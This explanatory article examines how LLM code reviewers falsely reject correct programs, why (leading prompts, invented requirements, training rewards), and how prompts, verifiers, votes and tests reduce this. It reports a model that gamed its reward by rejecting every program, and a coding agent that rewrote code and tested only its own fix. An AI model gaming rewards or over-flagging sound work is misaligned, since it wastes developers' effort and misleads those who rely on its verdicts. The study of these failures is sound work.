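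In both of Farrag's comparisons, the stronger model rejected fewer correct programs. When the models also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Haiku 18.6%, while Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4% and the smaller Qwen 3.8 Flash 18.4%.

Some of the rejections in this study were correct. Farrag examined the disputed programs and found real defects in 79 that an earlier audit had passed as correct. After correcting for this, the average false rejection rate for plain verdicts fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. In 22 cases the only defect appeared at an extreme numeric value, like the negative time limit in the timeout example, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such a program is wrong. If such programs are counted as correct, the rate is 5.0%.

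Even a low rate of false rejections matters when most of the code is sound. Suppose a reviewer rejects 3.7% of correct programs and catches 99% of buggy ones, as Farrag's models did on average after the correction. If 30 programs in 100 have a bug, about 8% of the rejections are false. That share rises to 25% if 10 have a bug, and to 79% if only one does. In a review loop, the first round deals with most of the real bugs, so the remaining findings are increasingly likely to be mistakes or trivia.

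### Does asking for bugs imply that there are some?

The wording of the request may be one cause of false findings. Asking a model to find and fix a bug implies that there is one, and chat models tend to agree with what a request implies. Farrag mentions this tendency as a possible reason why models edit correct code.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, had GPT-3.5 write programs and then either asked it whether the code was correct or told it that the code was wrong and asked whether it agreed. GPT-3.5 recognised 25% more of its own incorrect programs when told the code was wrong. Even then, it missed about two thirds of them.

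A premise in the prompt can also make a reviewer too lenient. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested how well two models detect code smells, which are signs of poor design. When the prompt stated that the code had already passed an automatic check, both models tended to agree, and they no longer found any cases of some smells.

So premises do shift verdicts, and wording has other effects too: Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that more elaborate prompts can lead models to reject more correct code. But a leading question can't be the whole cause, because models also report false bugs in response to neutral ones. The single-edit prompt used by Wang-Lin and colleagues stated that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and gave the model an easy way to decline, yet those runs had the highest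 damage rates. Mahmud asked whether a module was consistent with its specification and allowed the reviewers to abstain. (The prompt also warned them not to assume that code works because its syntax is valid, which may have made them a little more suspicious.)

### Does the model have one right answer in mind?

Wang-Lin and colleagues offer another explanation. There are usually many correct ways to write a program, but a model may have learned only one of them well. If it can rewrite the whole file, it produces that version and stops. But if it can change only a few lines at a time, it has to work with somebody else's version and may mistake an unfamiliar approach for an error.

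This would explain why single edits caused more damage and more cycles, but so would the difficulty of keeping a program consistent while changing it piece by piece. A better test would give a model many correct solutions to the same problem and check whether it is more likely to reject those that least resemble its own. Wang-Lin and colleagues had several solutions to each problem, but they do not report this comparison.

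Mahmud's analysis of false rejections gives some idea of how much the explanation could cover. It sorts the 86 false rejections by five of the reviewers, 61 of which came from GPT-4.1 mini:

- 15 objected to legal but less conventional ways of writing the code.
- 30 concerned timing and resets, often because the reviewer had invented a requirement that was not in the specification.
- 38 involved mistakes about what the code does, such as the number of bits in a value.
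- 3 came with an explanation that contradicted the verdict.

A preference for one style could explain the first 15 and perhaps some of the invented requirements, but it does not fit the largest group well. In one case from that group, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier, with a stated confidence of 98%, on the grounds that shifting a 4-bit number would cut off its top bits. Under Verilog's rules the result takes the width of its destination, which was 8 bits, so nothing is lost. This looks like an ordinary error in following the code. Several of the weaker reviewers made fewer errors when they had to write out their reasoning before the verdict.

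### Does training reward fault-finding?

Training could also make a model report too many faults, if the reward for catching a bug is larger than the penalty for inventing one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI faced this trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them when it trained CriticGPT, an early code reviewer. Human contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared several critiques of each altered program. A second model learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

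McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. They could adjust this balance while running the critic by generating 28 candidate critiques, adding a bonus to each one's score for every passage it criticised, and choosing the one with the highest total. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false claims.

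Most of the training programs had an inserted bug, so CriticGPT rarely saw code with nothing seriously wrong. McAleese and colleagues relied on inserted bugs because contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT did without the special training, although the researchers still considered the rate "quite high". This is somewhat surprising, since the training could have taught CriticGPT to assume that every program has a bug. The contractors were told to prefer accurate and concise critiques, which may have made up for the one-sided examples.

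*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives a more direct demonstration that rewards can cause false rejections. It describes a model that learned to judge programs and, in one test, earned its reward only for the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could collect most of the reward by rejecting everything. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it used its tools less and less. The full training method closes this shortcut by giving most of the credit for a rejection only if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail. (Programs that do not compile are an exception.)

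In a second test, with a larger penalty for accepting a wrong program, a higher proportion of the programs the model accepted were correct. But on hard problems, it accepted only 63% of correct programs, down from 77%. A developer who penalises missed bugs heavily should therefore expect the model to reject more correct code.

By late 2025, OpenAI was deliberately training its code reviewer in the opposite direction. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepted that it would miss a few more bugs. They want the reviewer to report findings for which this quantity is as large as possible:

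(chance it is correct × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a developer takes 10 minutes to check a finding and loses another 20 if it is a false alarm. In the timeout example, the finding about the wrong unit might have a 90% chance of being correct and save 10 hours of work later. Its value is 0.9 × 600 − 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 528 minutes. The finding about negative values of `limit` is even more likely to be correct, say 95%, but it might save only two minutes on average because callers are unlikely to pass a negative number. Its value is 0.95 × 2 − 10 − 0.05 × 20, or about −9 minutes, so the reviewer should not report it. In an automatic loop, the value of a finding should also include a deduction for the code that the agent adds in response and the time spent reviewing that code.

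Trębacz and colleagues distinguish this reviewer from the automatic checkers that OpenAI uses to train models to write code. Those checkers are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, so some false alarms are acceptable. Using one model for both purposes risks teaching the code-writing model to satisfy an oversensitive checker with overly cautious output. A review loop could then pair a reviewer that requests unnecessary guards with an agent that writes them unprompted.

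The approach seems to have worked, by OpenAI's own assessment. Given just the diff and a standard prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole repository and letting it run code reduced the false alarms, and dedicated training reduced them further. The resulting reviewer comments on only 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent.

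This restraint does not necessarily carry over to other uses of the same company's models. In a small additional test, Farrag asked OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, to judge 143 correct and 157 buggy Python programs, explain any problem and propose a fix. Without using its special review mode, the agent caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the average of the six chat models on the same set. (Some of those programs may have had real defects, since this figure predates the correction.) Being able to run code did little to stop the agent from rejecting correct programs. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews and rejected the program in all 171. In 168 of them, it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix.

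## Writing the reviewer's instructions

A team can rarely retrain its reviewing model, but it can rewrite the prompt in a few minutes. The prompt's wording affects how much sound code a model rejects, although the effect is smaller with current models than the first large study suggested.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen gave models a short Python function with a written requirement, and varied how much the models had to write in response. With the shortest prompt, a model only had to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement. With a longer prompt, it also had to give a brief explanation. With the full prompt, it had to give a verdict and, if the verdict was "no", explain it by pointing to particular lines or behaviour, and provide a corrected version of the code.

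The functions came from more than 700 programming tasks in three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged the programs without running them: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

Models asked only for a verdict rejected 41.9% of correct programs, averaged over models and benchmarks. This false rejection rate rose to 51.0% when they were also asked for an explanation, and to 60.7% with the full prompt. The share of buggy programs they accepted fell only from 11.5% to 7.9%. The effect varied widely between models. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%, while Gemini's rose from 34.7% to 39.6%.

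Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48%) were general claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that nobody had stated, 13% on a boundary mistake that was not there, and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style and speed were rare, so an instruction to ignore style would have prevented few of these rejections.

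### The same prompts with current models

Farrag's November 2026 study repeated this experiment with six current models. The table shows the false rejection rates from both studies and how Farrag's rates change as the scoring improves.

| Models and scoring | Verdict only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
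| Farrag's six models, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Scoring was the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the drop from 60.7% to 20.3%. Better models are the obvious explanation, but Farrag also used different sampling settings and a different system prompt, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

The further drop, from 20.3% to 5.9%, comes largely from mistakes in the benchmarks. In the original study's published code, the MBPP tests put their checks inside a function but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the function, all the buggy programs failed, and so did 26 of the 533 entries that the benchmark listed as correct.

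Those 533 entries also covered only 91 different requirements, so each program appeared about six times on average. Eight faulty programs were labelled "correct" and appeared 46 times in total, so a model that rightly rejected one of them lost marks for every copy. More than half of the buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the models were instructed to ignore. In 28 cases indentation was the only fault, so a model that followed its instructions was marked wrong.

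For the audited figures, Farrag removed the programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The adjudicated figures also account for the real defects that Farrag later found in supposedly correct programs, but they may be slightly too low because Farrag looked mainly at programs that a model had already rejected.

With current models, the full prompt raised the rate of rejecting correct programs by 5.4 percentage points on the audited programs and by 2.2 after adjudication, compared with 18.8 points in the original study. The increase is smaller because current models start from a much lower rate. Asking for more still makes models stricter by a similar proportion. The full prompt led the original models to reject 1.45 times as many correct programs, and the current ones about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many, depending on the scoring.

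The full prompt affected stronger models less. It raised false rejections by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and by 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash but 2.1 for the larger Qwen 3.7 Plus. The choice of model also matters more than the choice between these prompts, because the models differed so widely when asked for a plain verdict. The underlying model may also explain why OpenAI's coding agent rejected so many correct programs (18.2%), since GPT-6 Luna, a chat model from the same company, rejected 16.8% without any tools.

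### What the longer prompt buys

A reviewer in a loop has to give more than a verdict, because the coding agent needs to know what to change. The two prompts caught nearly the same share of buggy programs, about 99%, but the full prompt also produced usable repairs. Farrag's six models proposed 3,643 fixes for buggy programs, and 93.1% of them passed the tests. On the tasks with the strongest tests, 85.1% passed.

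The models also proposed 406 fixes for programs labeled "correct". Of the edited programs, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed them, and 21 did not run, usually because the model had changed a method's name or return type. In total, 71 edits (17.5%) broke the program. Some of the 406 edits repaired a real defect that the label had missed. When Farrag excluded programs later shown to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 edits (28.9%) broke working code.

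The full prompt is probably worth using in the first round of a loop. If 10 programs in 100 have a bug, then at the adjudicated rates it would add about two false rejections and produce nine working repairs. This tradeoff gets worse in later rounds, as fewer real bugs remain.

A loop could ask for only a verdict first, then request a diagnosis after a rejection. Farrag mentions this design but did not test it. Asking again sometimes changes the answer. The study happened to sample 167 rejections of correct programs twice, and 28 became acceptances the second time.

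### Two instructions for the timeout change

The prompts in these experiments differ only in what the model has to produce. A real instruction also settles what counts as a problem and which code is open to criticism. For the timeout change, a poor one might read:

```
You are a meticulous senior engineer. Review this change thoroughly.
Find every bug, risk and possible improvement. Consider edge cases,
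error handling, security, performance, naming, documentation and tests.
Suggest a fix for each problem.
```

A model that follows this instruction has good reason to produce all three findings from the first review, including the guard on `limit`. It could also ask for a second attempt after a timeout, a log message and a comment above the function. A better instruction might read:

```
Purpose: fetchRate should give up after five seconds and return the last
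known rate. Any other error should still reach the caller.

Report only problems that this change causes or exposes. Check the callers
and the documentation of any function the change relies on. For each
problem, give:
- the line
- something that can happen on the site today, and what then goes wrong
- the part of the purpose, or the project rule, that this breaks
- the smallest correction

Request a test only if it would have caught a problem you report.
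Leave out style, unlikely inputs and general advice.
List serious bugs in unrelated older code under "Older code". The coding
agent will not act on that list.
If nothing qualifies, answer "No findings".
```

The wrong time unit meets every condition. Any visit to a price page triggers the bug. The site gives up after five milliseconds, although the intended wait is five seconds, and the smallest fix is to change 5 to 5000. The guard on `limit` fails the second condition because every caller uses the default. Of the requested tests, only the one with a slow server would have caught the bug. If that test takes ten lines, the diff is 22 lines long at the end of the round instead of 40.

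This assumes that the model follows its instructions. Nobody has tested the two instructions against each other, and the evidence for most of the differences between them is the experience of teams that review a lot of code. Both call for a correction, so even the better one has the drawback that Jin and Chen measured.

### What counts as a finding

The demand for a concrete failure and a broken requirement has indirect evidence behind it. Jin and Chen recommend making a reviewer cite the clause that the code violates and give an input that shows the violation, and keeping possible risks separate from confirmed faults. This fits their data, since so many false rejections were broad claims about faulty logic. But they did not test it as a prompt, and a model can invent a convincing failure. (The remedy they did test runs the model's proposed fix and compares it with the original code.)

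Practitioners have arrived at much the same rule. In *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews*, mergesort (2026) published the instructions now used for reviews at the company Pursuit, after tiring of long reviews that were mostly filler. Each finding must identify a trigger that can actually occur and its consequence, and bugs that depend on the input still count. The instructions exclude style preferences, speculation, general best practice and blanket requests for tests. Each finding must also include the smallest useful correction, which should help keep the coding agent from changing more than necessary. mergesort reports that the reviews became far shorter and more useful, but gives no counts from before and after.

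The largest published example comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It first gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model invented syntax errors and advised engineers to "consider adding error handling" to functions that already had it. The company now runs up to seven specialised reviewers, each with a list of things to report and a list of things to ignore.

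The security reviewer, for instance, may report only what is "exploitable or concretely dangerous". It looks for command injection, ways around a login, passwords in the code, and unchecked input from untrusted sources. It must leave out theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions, extra layers of defence where the main one is adequate, and suggestions to use a different library. Cloudflare's engineers concluded that these exclusions provided most of the prompts' value.

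In one month, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes an average of 2.7 times each and produced about 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare says the exclusion lists are a large part of why this number is low, but reports no comparison without them. A coordinating model also discards weak findings before anyone sees them, so the lists are not the only reason.

Even 1.2 findings per review, or about 3.3 over the life of a change, could keep a loop running. More than half of the findings that Cloudflare breaks down by severity were "suggestions", the lowest of its three levels. An engineer can ignore a suggestion, but an agent told to fix everything will write code for it, so the reviewer's and the agent's instructions must match on which levels require an edit.

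The number of reviewers at Cloudflare also depends on the size of the diff. A change of at most ten lines normally gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, while a change of more than 100 lines gets the full set. This saves money on small changes, but in an automatic loop, a change that grew past 100 lines would get more reviewers, each with its own list of things to look for.

### Whether older code is in scope

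A reviewer can find an almost unlimited number of problems in old code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team's own reviewer at Anthropic was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change. If an agent then repairs what the reviewer finds there, a small change turns into a general overhaul of the surrounding files, even when every finding is correct.

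Some teams want the reviewer to look beyond the change itself. *Teaching Claude to Smell Code*, by an engineer at ZenBusiness, describes deliberately having the reviewer examine the surrounding functions and the chain of calls that leads to the change. It argues that the developer already understands this part of the program and has set aside time for it, and that a good change can still fail if the function around it is bad. But the engineer also considers how large the original task was before asking for more. This broader review makes sense when a person decides what to do with the comment, but less sense when an agent will act on it within minutes.

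Bugs in older code can be serious. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system. The reviewer noticed that an existing bug next to the change silently erased the stored encryption keys on every synchronisation. A reviewer told to look only at changed lines would have missed it.

It helps to let the reviewer report a bug without requiring a fix in the same pull request. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its hosted reviewer, describes a "Pre-existing" label for bugs that the change did not introduce. A team can let the coding agent skip these bugs, then create separate tasks for the serious ones. The "Older code" list in the better instruction serves the same purpose.

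The boundary should follow the effect of a change, because the affected lines may lie outside the diff. Suppose `lastRate`, which the timeout change does not touch, returns nothing when the site has no stored rate. The function may have had this flaw for years, but the code now calls it after every timeout, and some visitors will see a page without prices. Cloudflare excludes unchanged code only if the change does not affect it, and mergesort includes bugs that a change "exposed". Both rules would allow this finding.

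### What the reviewer gets to read

A reviewer with only the diff has to guess at the rest of the program. OpenAI's test with GPT-5 is some evidence for giving the reviewer the whole repository, but the model could also run code in that test, so the result does not show how much access to the repository helped by itself.

The purpose of the change is worth including too. The ZenBusiness reviewer reads the description and the linked task before the code, as its author does. Stating the purpose gives the coding agent something to check findings against, but it doesn't stop a model from adding requirements. Jin and Chen's models were given a purpose and still added them. Because descriptions can be wrong, mergesort's instructions tell the reviewer to treat them, and earlier comments, as context, not proof.

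From the second round on, the reviewer should also see the outcome of its earlier findings. Cloudflare gives its reviewer the previous review and the status of each comment. The reviewer leaves out findings the author has fixed and treats a developer's "won't fix" reply as settling the matter. An automatic loop similarly needs to pass the agent's reasons for dismissing a finding to the next review. Without them, the reviewer can ask for the guard on `limit` again every round.

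Some files are better left out of the review. Cloudflare removes lists of package versions, compressed files and most machine-generated code before the review begins. It keeps generated database migrations because they change how the system stores its data.

Adding instructions can make a reviewer less reliable. ZenBusiness's first prompt was 440 lines long, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 regularly missed parts of it. Later, with a newer model, each added task seemed to make another less reliable, until the engineer divided the work between two agents. Anthropic likewise warns that a long file of review rules weakens the important ones.

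Better wording can't fully make up for a reviewer that can't follow the code. At ZenBusiness, Claude Sonnet reported deliberate, sophisticated code by the stronger Claude Opus as incorrect. The company solved the problem by moving the main review to Opus.

### Severity, confidence and empty reviews

Anthropic's hosted reviewer takes its local rules from `REVIEW.md`, which a team keeps with its code. The software puts this file into the prompt of every reviewing agent, ahead of the standard guidance. By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would cause trouble in production and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can use the file to redefine what counts as "Important", name files to skip, or require the reviewer to cite a specific line for any claim about behaviour.

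Two of the options in Anthropic's documentation are directly relevant to growth. One caps the nits listed, for example at five per review, and gives only a count of the rest. The other drops new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not reach "round seven on style alone". The documentation gives no measurements for either, but the second should at least keep the loop from making style changes to its own fixes. Capping the total number of findings would be riskier because it could hide a real bug, and mergesort's instructions forbid leaving one out to meet a limit.

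Claude Code's local review command, `/code-review`, has a similar setting, with effort levels from `low` to `max`. At `low` and `medium` it reports only its highest-confidence findings, while from `high` upwards it covers more and includes less certain ones. This is the same trade-off as in CriticGPT, but Anthropic does not publish how many true and false findings each level adds. A sensible arrangement might be to run one review at `high` for a person to read and use `low` for the automatic rounds, but no experiment supports this yet. The command keeps using the last level the user typed, so one thorough review can make later ones report more findings. Osmani advises setting the level again whenever the risk changes.

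Limits written in `REVIEW.md` have no effect when the loop runs locally. `/code-review` reads the project's general instructions in `CLAUDE.md` but not `REVIEW.md`, and `/ship` uses the same command when it runs its own review. Limits matter more for the local command because it reports possible simplifications and efficiency improvements as well as bugs.

Moving everything into `CLAUDE.md` also has a drawback, because the hosted reviewer reports new violations of that file as nits. Anthropic's course material recommends adding a correction to `CLAUDE.md` whenever a review reports the same mistake twice. Each correction may prevent a repeat, but it also adds a rule for the reviewer to enforce. The same material suggests that the technical lead rate findings and adjust the cap on nits once a month.

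Finally, the reviewer needs an acceptable way to report that it found nothing. mergesort's file states that "a review with no findings is valid" and gives the exact sentence to use. The surrounding software can recognise a fixed sentence and stop the loop. The sentence may also reduce the pressure to produce a finding, but the models in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment still broke correct programs despite having the option to answer "None".

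mergesort also allows up to two optional suggestions for future work, in a separate part of the review. This may work better than a plain ban. ZenBusiness had tried to stop Claude from scattering small summaries through its reviews, and succeeded only after giving the summary a section of its own. In a loop, the agent must then have orders to leave the optional section alone.

### What a narrow instruction may miss

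Every exclusion also removes some good findings. The rule against style comments would suppress a suggestion to rename `limit` to `limitMs`, even though that name might have prevented the original bug and would make the unit clear to the next person who calls the function. A reviewer told to ignore unlikely inputs would probably also leave out the defects that Farrag found at extreme numeric values.

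"Unlikely" is a particularly poor test for security problems, because an attacker chooses the input. If the site ever let visitors set `limit` through a web address, a negative value would become plausible. Cloudflare's security reviewer therefore has to report missing checks on untrusted input, even though it ignores other theoretical risks. A team that writes one instruction for all kinds of problems should make the same exception.

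A narrow review also does not question the purpose of a change. If the checkout page uses `fetchRate` as well, the timeout change could make it charge customers at yesterday's rate. A reviewer that only compares the code with its stated purpose would not object, because the code does what the developer asked for. Wider instructions would still miss some of these cases. Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewers regularly struggle to judge the direction of a design, the effects of a change on other systems, and bugs that depend on exact timing.

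One way to limit the loss is to run a broad review once, before the loop starts or after it ends, and send the results to a person. The narrow instruction then applies only to the rounds in which an agent acts on the reviewer's comments.

A team can also test the wording of its instructions on its own past changes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer and keeps a change to the prompt, tools or model only if the score goes up. This is better than judging a prompt by how pleasant its reviews are to read. But a test set of only incidents can't reveal false findings, and the poor instruction for the timeout change might score very well on it. The set also needs ordinary changes that caused no trouble, where the right answer is usually "No findings".

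A team can consider the results alongside its revert rate, the share of merged changes it later has to undo. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that this share fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026, while the number of merged pull requests more than doubled. The Claude Code team changed many parts of its process in that period, so these figures don't isolate the prompt's effect. Still, a rise in reverts would be an early sign that a team narrowing its instructions has cut too much.

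## Checking findings before the coding agent acts on them

Even a well-instructed reviewer reports some problems that do not exist and some that do not matter. A loop can check each finding before the coding agent sees it. The check has to settle whether the finding is true and whether it is worth a change. The two answers often differ, as they do for four possible findings on the timeout change:

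| Finding | Is it true? | Is it worth a change? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is in the wrong unit | Yes | Yes |
| No test covers a slow server | Yes | Yes, since the test would have caught the bug |
| `limit` could be negative | Yes | Probably not, since every caller uses the default |
| The function never returns the stored rate | No | No |

A check that looks only at truth stops the last finding and lets the guard on `limit` through, along with every other valid nit.

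### Why developers reject findings

Developers' replies to automated reviewers suggest how much a truth check would leave behind. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had a developer's reply, from 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, passed 7.3% to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. (The researchers sorted a sample by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest.)

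Of the rejected comments, 43.3% reported a problem that did not exist. Another 42.0% were valid, but the developer had chosen the simpler code on purpose or just preferred it. The rest either fell outside the purpose of the pull request (10.0%) or concerned something the project had already dealt with (4.7%). Filtering out every comment about a nonexistent problem would have left more than half of the rejected comments in place.

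In one of these cases, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling around a call to a server. The function did lack it, but the developer replied that the project was still a prototype and didn't need it. CodeRabbit's version was four lines longer, and an agent told to fix everything would have added those lines.

The 56.3% probably overstates how often developers reject comments. About nine in ten of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects had no reply, and a developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying. The share of rejections fell by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. Among the rejected comments, valid but unwanted ones became more common, while the combined share of false, redundant and out-of-scope ones fell. If this shift continues, checking whether a finding is worth a change will matter more as reviewers improve.

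Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, report a friendlier reception. They examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects and found that the projects had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. But anyone with the right permissions can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so these are not acceptance rates either. The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Developers defended the code as intentional in 112 of them and called the suggestion incorrect in only 67. (In another 114 they had accepted the comment and not marked it.)

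Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its own engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is good evidence that the findings are mostly true, although some engineers may not bother to mark a wrong one. It is weaker evidence that the findings justify changing the code, because an engineer can ignore a true but trivial finding without marking it. A coding agent that treats every unmarked finding as a task will act on the trivial ones too.

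The same announcement reports an average of 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. A change that grows in a loop is therefore likely to produce more findings to check in later rounds, even if the new code is no worse than the old.

### Asking another model to refute the finding

The simplest check uses a second model. The software running the loop gives the model one finding in a fresh session, without the reviewer's reasoning, and asks it to disprove the finding from the code. If the model can't confirm the finding, the software discards it.

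This check can easily become a formality. alexop.dev's *I Rebuilt Cloudflare's AI Code Review in a 250-Line Workflow* describes a first version in which, as at Cloudflare, one coordinating model read all the findings together and was supposed to drop the weak ones. The model confirmed all 43 findings. The developer attributes this to the findings all looking reasonable side by side, which gave the model no reason to single any out.

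The developer then made three changes. Each finding went to its own verifier, which saw no other findings. The verifiers ran on Claude Opus, a stronger model than the Claude Sonnet used for the reviews. They also treated each finding as wrong unless the source code proved it correct.

A diagram of the new version shows it dropping 14 false findings. The post does not explain how the developer knew they were false, and because all three changes came at once, their separate effects are unknown. Most of the original 43 findings may even have been true. A team can test its own verifier by mixing in a few findings the team knows are false, such as the claim that `fetchRate` never returns the stored rate, and a few it knows are true. If the verifier confirms or refutes all of them, it is not useful.

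alexop.dev's prompt also tells the verifier to reject findings that rely on unlikely conditions or concern only style. This mixes the two questions, so a rejected finding could be either false or unimportant. For the timeout change, a prompt that keeps them apart might read:

```
Here is one finding about this change. Assume that it is wrong
and try to disprove it from the code.

TRUE: yes or no. Answer "yes" only if you can name the lines
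and an input or event that leads to the failure.
WORTH A CHANGE: yes or no. Answer "yes" only if leaving the code
alone would break the stated purpose or harm a user today.

Do not report anything else.
```

The last line matters because a verifier that reads the code closely may report new findings. Nobody has measured how well this prompt works.

Two details of the workflow would need to change in an automatic loop. First, to save money, the workflow verifies only critical findings and warnings, and passes on suggestions labeled as unverified. An agent would have to leave those suggestions alone. Second, if a verifier fails because the model is overloaded, its finding disappears without notice. That is tolerable for a tool on one developer's laptop, but a loop should record "not checked" separately from "refuted", or an outage will look like a clean review.

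### Letting several models vote

The Claude Code team uses several verifiers. According to Wang, multiple agents search each pull request for bugs in parallel, verifiers vote on each finding, and the software ranks the remaining findings by severity. Any finding still open blocks the merge.

The voting rule determines which mistakes get through. Suppose three verifiers each wrongly confirm 30% of false findings and wrongly refute 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two confirm a false finding is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The other figures use the same calculation.

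| Rule for keeping a finding | False findings kept | True findings lost |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier confirms it | 30% | 10% |
| At least two of three confirm it | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three confirm it | 2.7% | 27.1% |

A majority vote mostly protects true findings, while a unanimous vote removes nearly all the false ones but also discards about a quarter of the real bugs. Unanimity therefore suits later rounds, when few serious bugs should be left, better than the first.

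In practice, verifiers do not make independent mistakes. Mahmud's reviewers mostly repeated their own mistakes, and when Farrag happened to send 3,341 requests twice, only 88 verdicts changed. Using three copies of one model is therefore not much better than using one. Different models should help more, though they may share some habits. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the four most common kinds of explanation for false rejections were the same for all five models.

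### Running a test or an example

Running the program gives the check evidence that does not come from a model's reading of the code, but that evidence has to be relevant to the finding. Farrag ran the examples printed in each program's requirement and showed the reviewers the program's actual and expected outputs and whether they matched. This lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by 1.5 percentage points, from about 16% to 14.4%. With the labels corrected for defects Farrag later found, the reduction was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

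The evidence also made some correct verdicts wrong. On correct programs, 57 acceptances became rejections, while 96 rejections became acceptances. Claude Opus 5.5's false rejection rate rose by 2.4 points, although some of its answers with the evidence came through different software, which may explain part of the rise.

One likely reason for the weak effect is that a reviewer who objects to a program usually has some other input in mind. Passing the printed examples doesn't answer that objection. A test written for the particular finding does. For the wrong unit, it could look like this, with helper functions that store an old rate and start a slow stand-in server:

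```js
test("waits for a server that takes one second", async () => {
  saveRate("EUR", 1.05);
  startServer({ rate: 1.08, delay: 1000 });
  assert.equal(await fetchRate("EUR"), 1.08);
});
```

The software should run this test on the code under review before anyone edits it. The site gives up after five milliseconds and returns 1.05, so the test fails, which confirms the finding. The test passes after the change from 5 to 5000. For the false finding about the stored rate, a test with a server that never replies would pass immediately, so the software could discard the finding.

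A coding agent can easily rewrite code without first testing the original. In Farrag's additional experiment, the agent ran code in just over half of its reviews, and when it did, it nearly always ran only its own rewritten version. Such a run can show that the new version works, but not whether the old one was broken.

A failing test supports a finding only if the test's expected result is right. A reviewer could write a test that calls `fetchRate("EUR", -1)` and expects a particular error message. The test would fail because the function lacks that message, even though nobody asked for it. The expected result should come from the stated purpose of the change or the project's documentation. Even then, the test confirms only that the finding is true.

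Some true findings are hard to reproduce, such as bugs that depend on exact timing between two processes, so a loop that discards every finding without a failing test will lose them. The loop can instead send serious findings it can't reproduce to a person. The software can run the tests in a temporary copy of the code and keep only those that caught a real bug, so the other tests don't lengthen the diff.

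### Comparing the code with its proposed fix

A reviewer that proposes a fix gives the software a second program to run. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. Whenever a model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generated from the requirement. It then decided as follows:

| Result of running both versions | Decision |
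|---|---|
| Both pass, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Overturn the rejection, because the fix was unnecessary |
| The original passes and the fix fails | Overturn the rejection, because the fix does damage |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Keep the rejection |
| Both fail | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

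The filter cut the average false rejection rate across five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It also let through a few more buggy programs. For example, GPT-4o accepted 1.8% of the buggy HumanEval programs with the filter and none without it.

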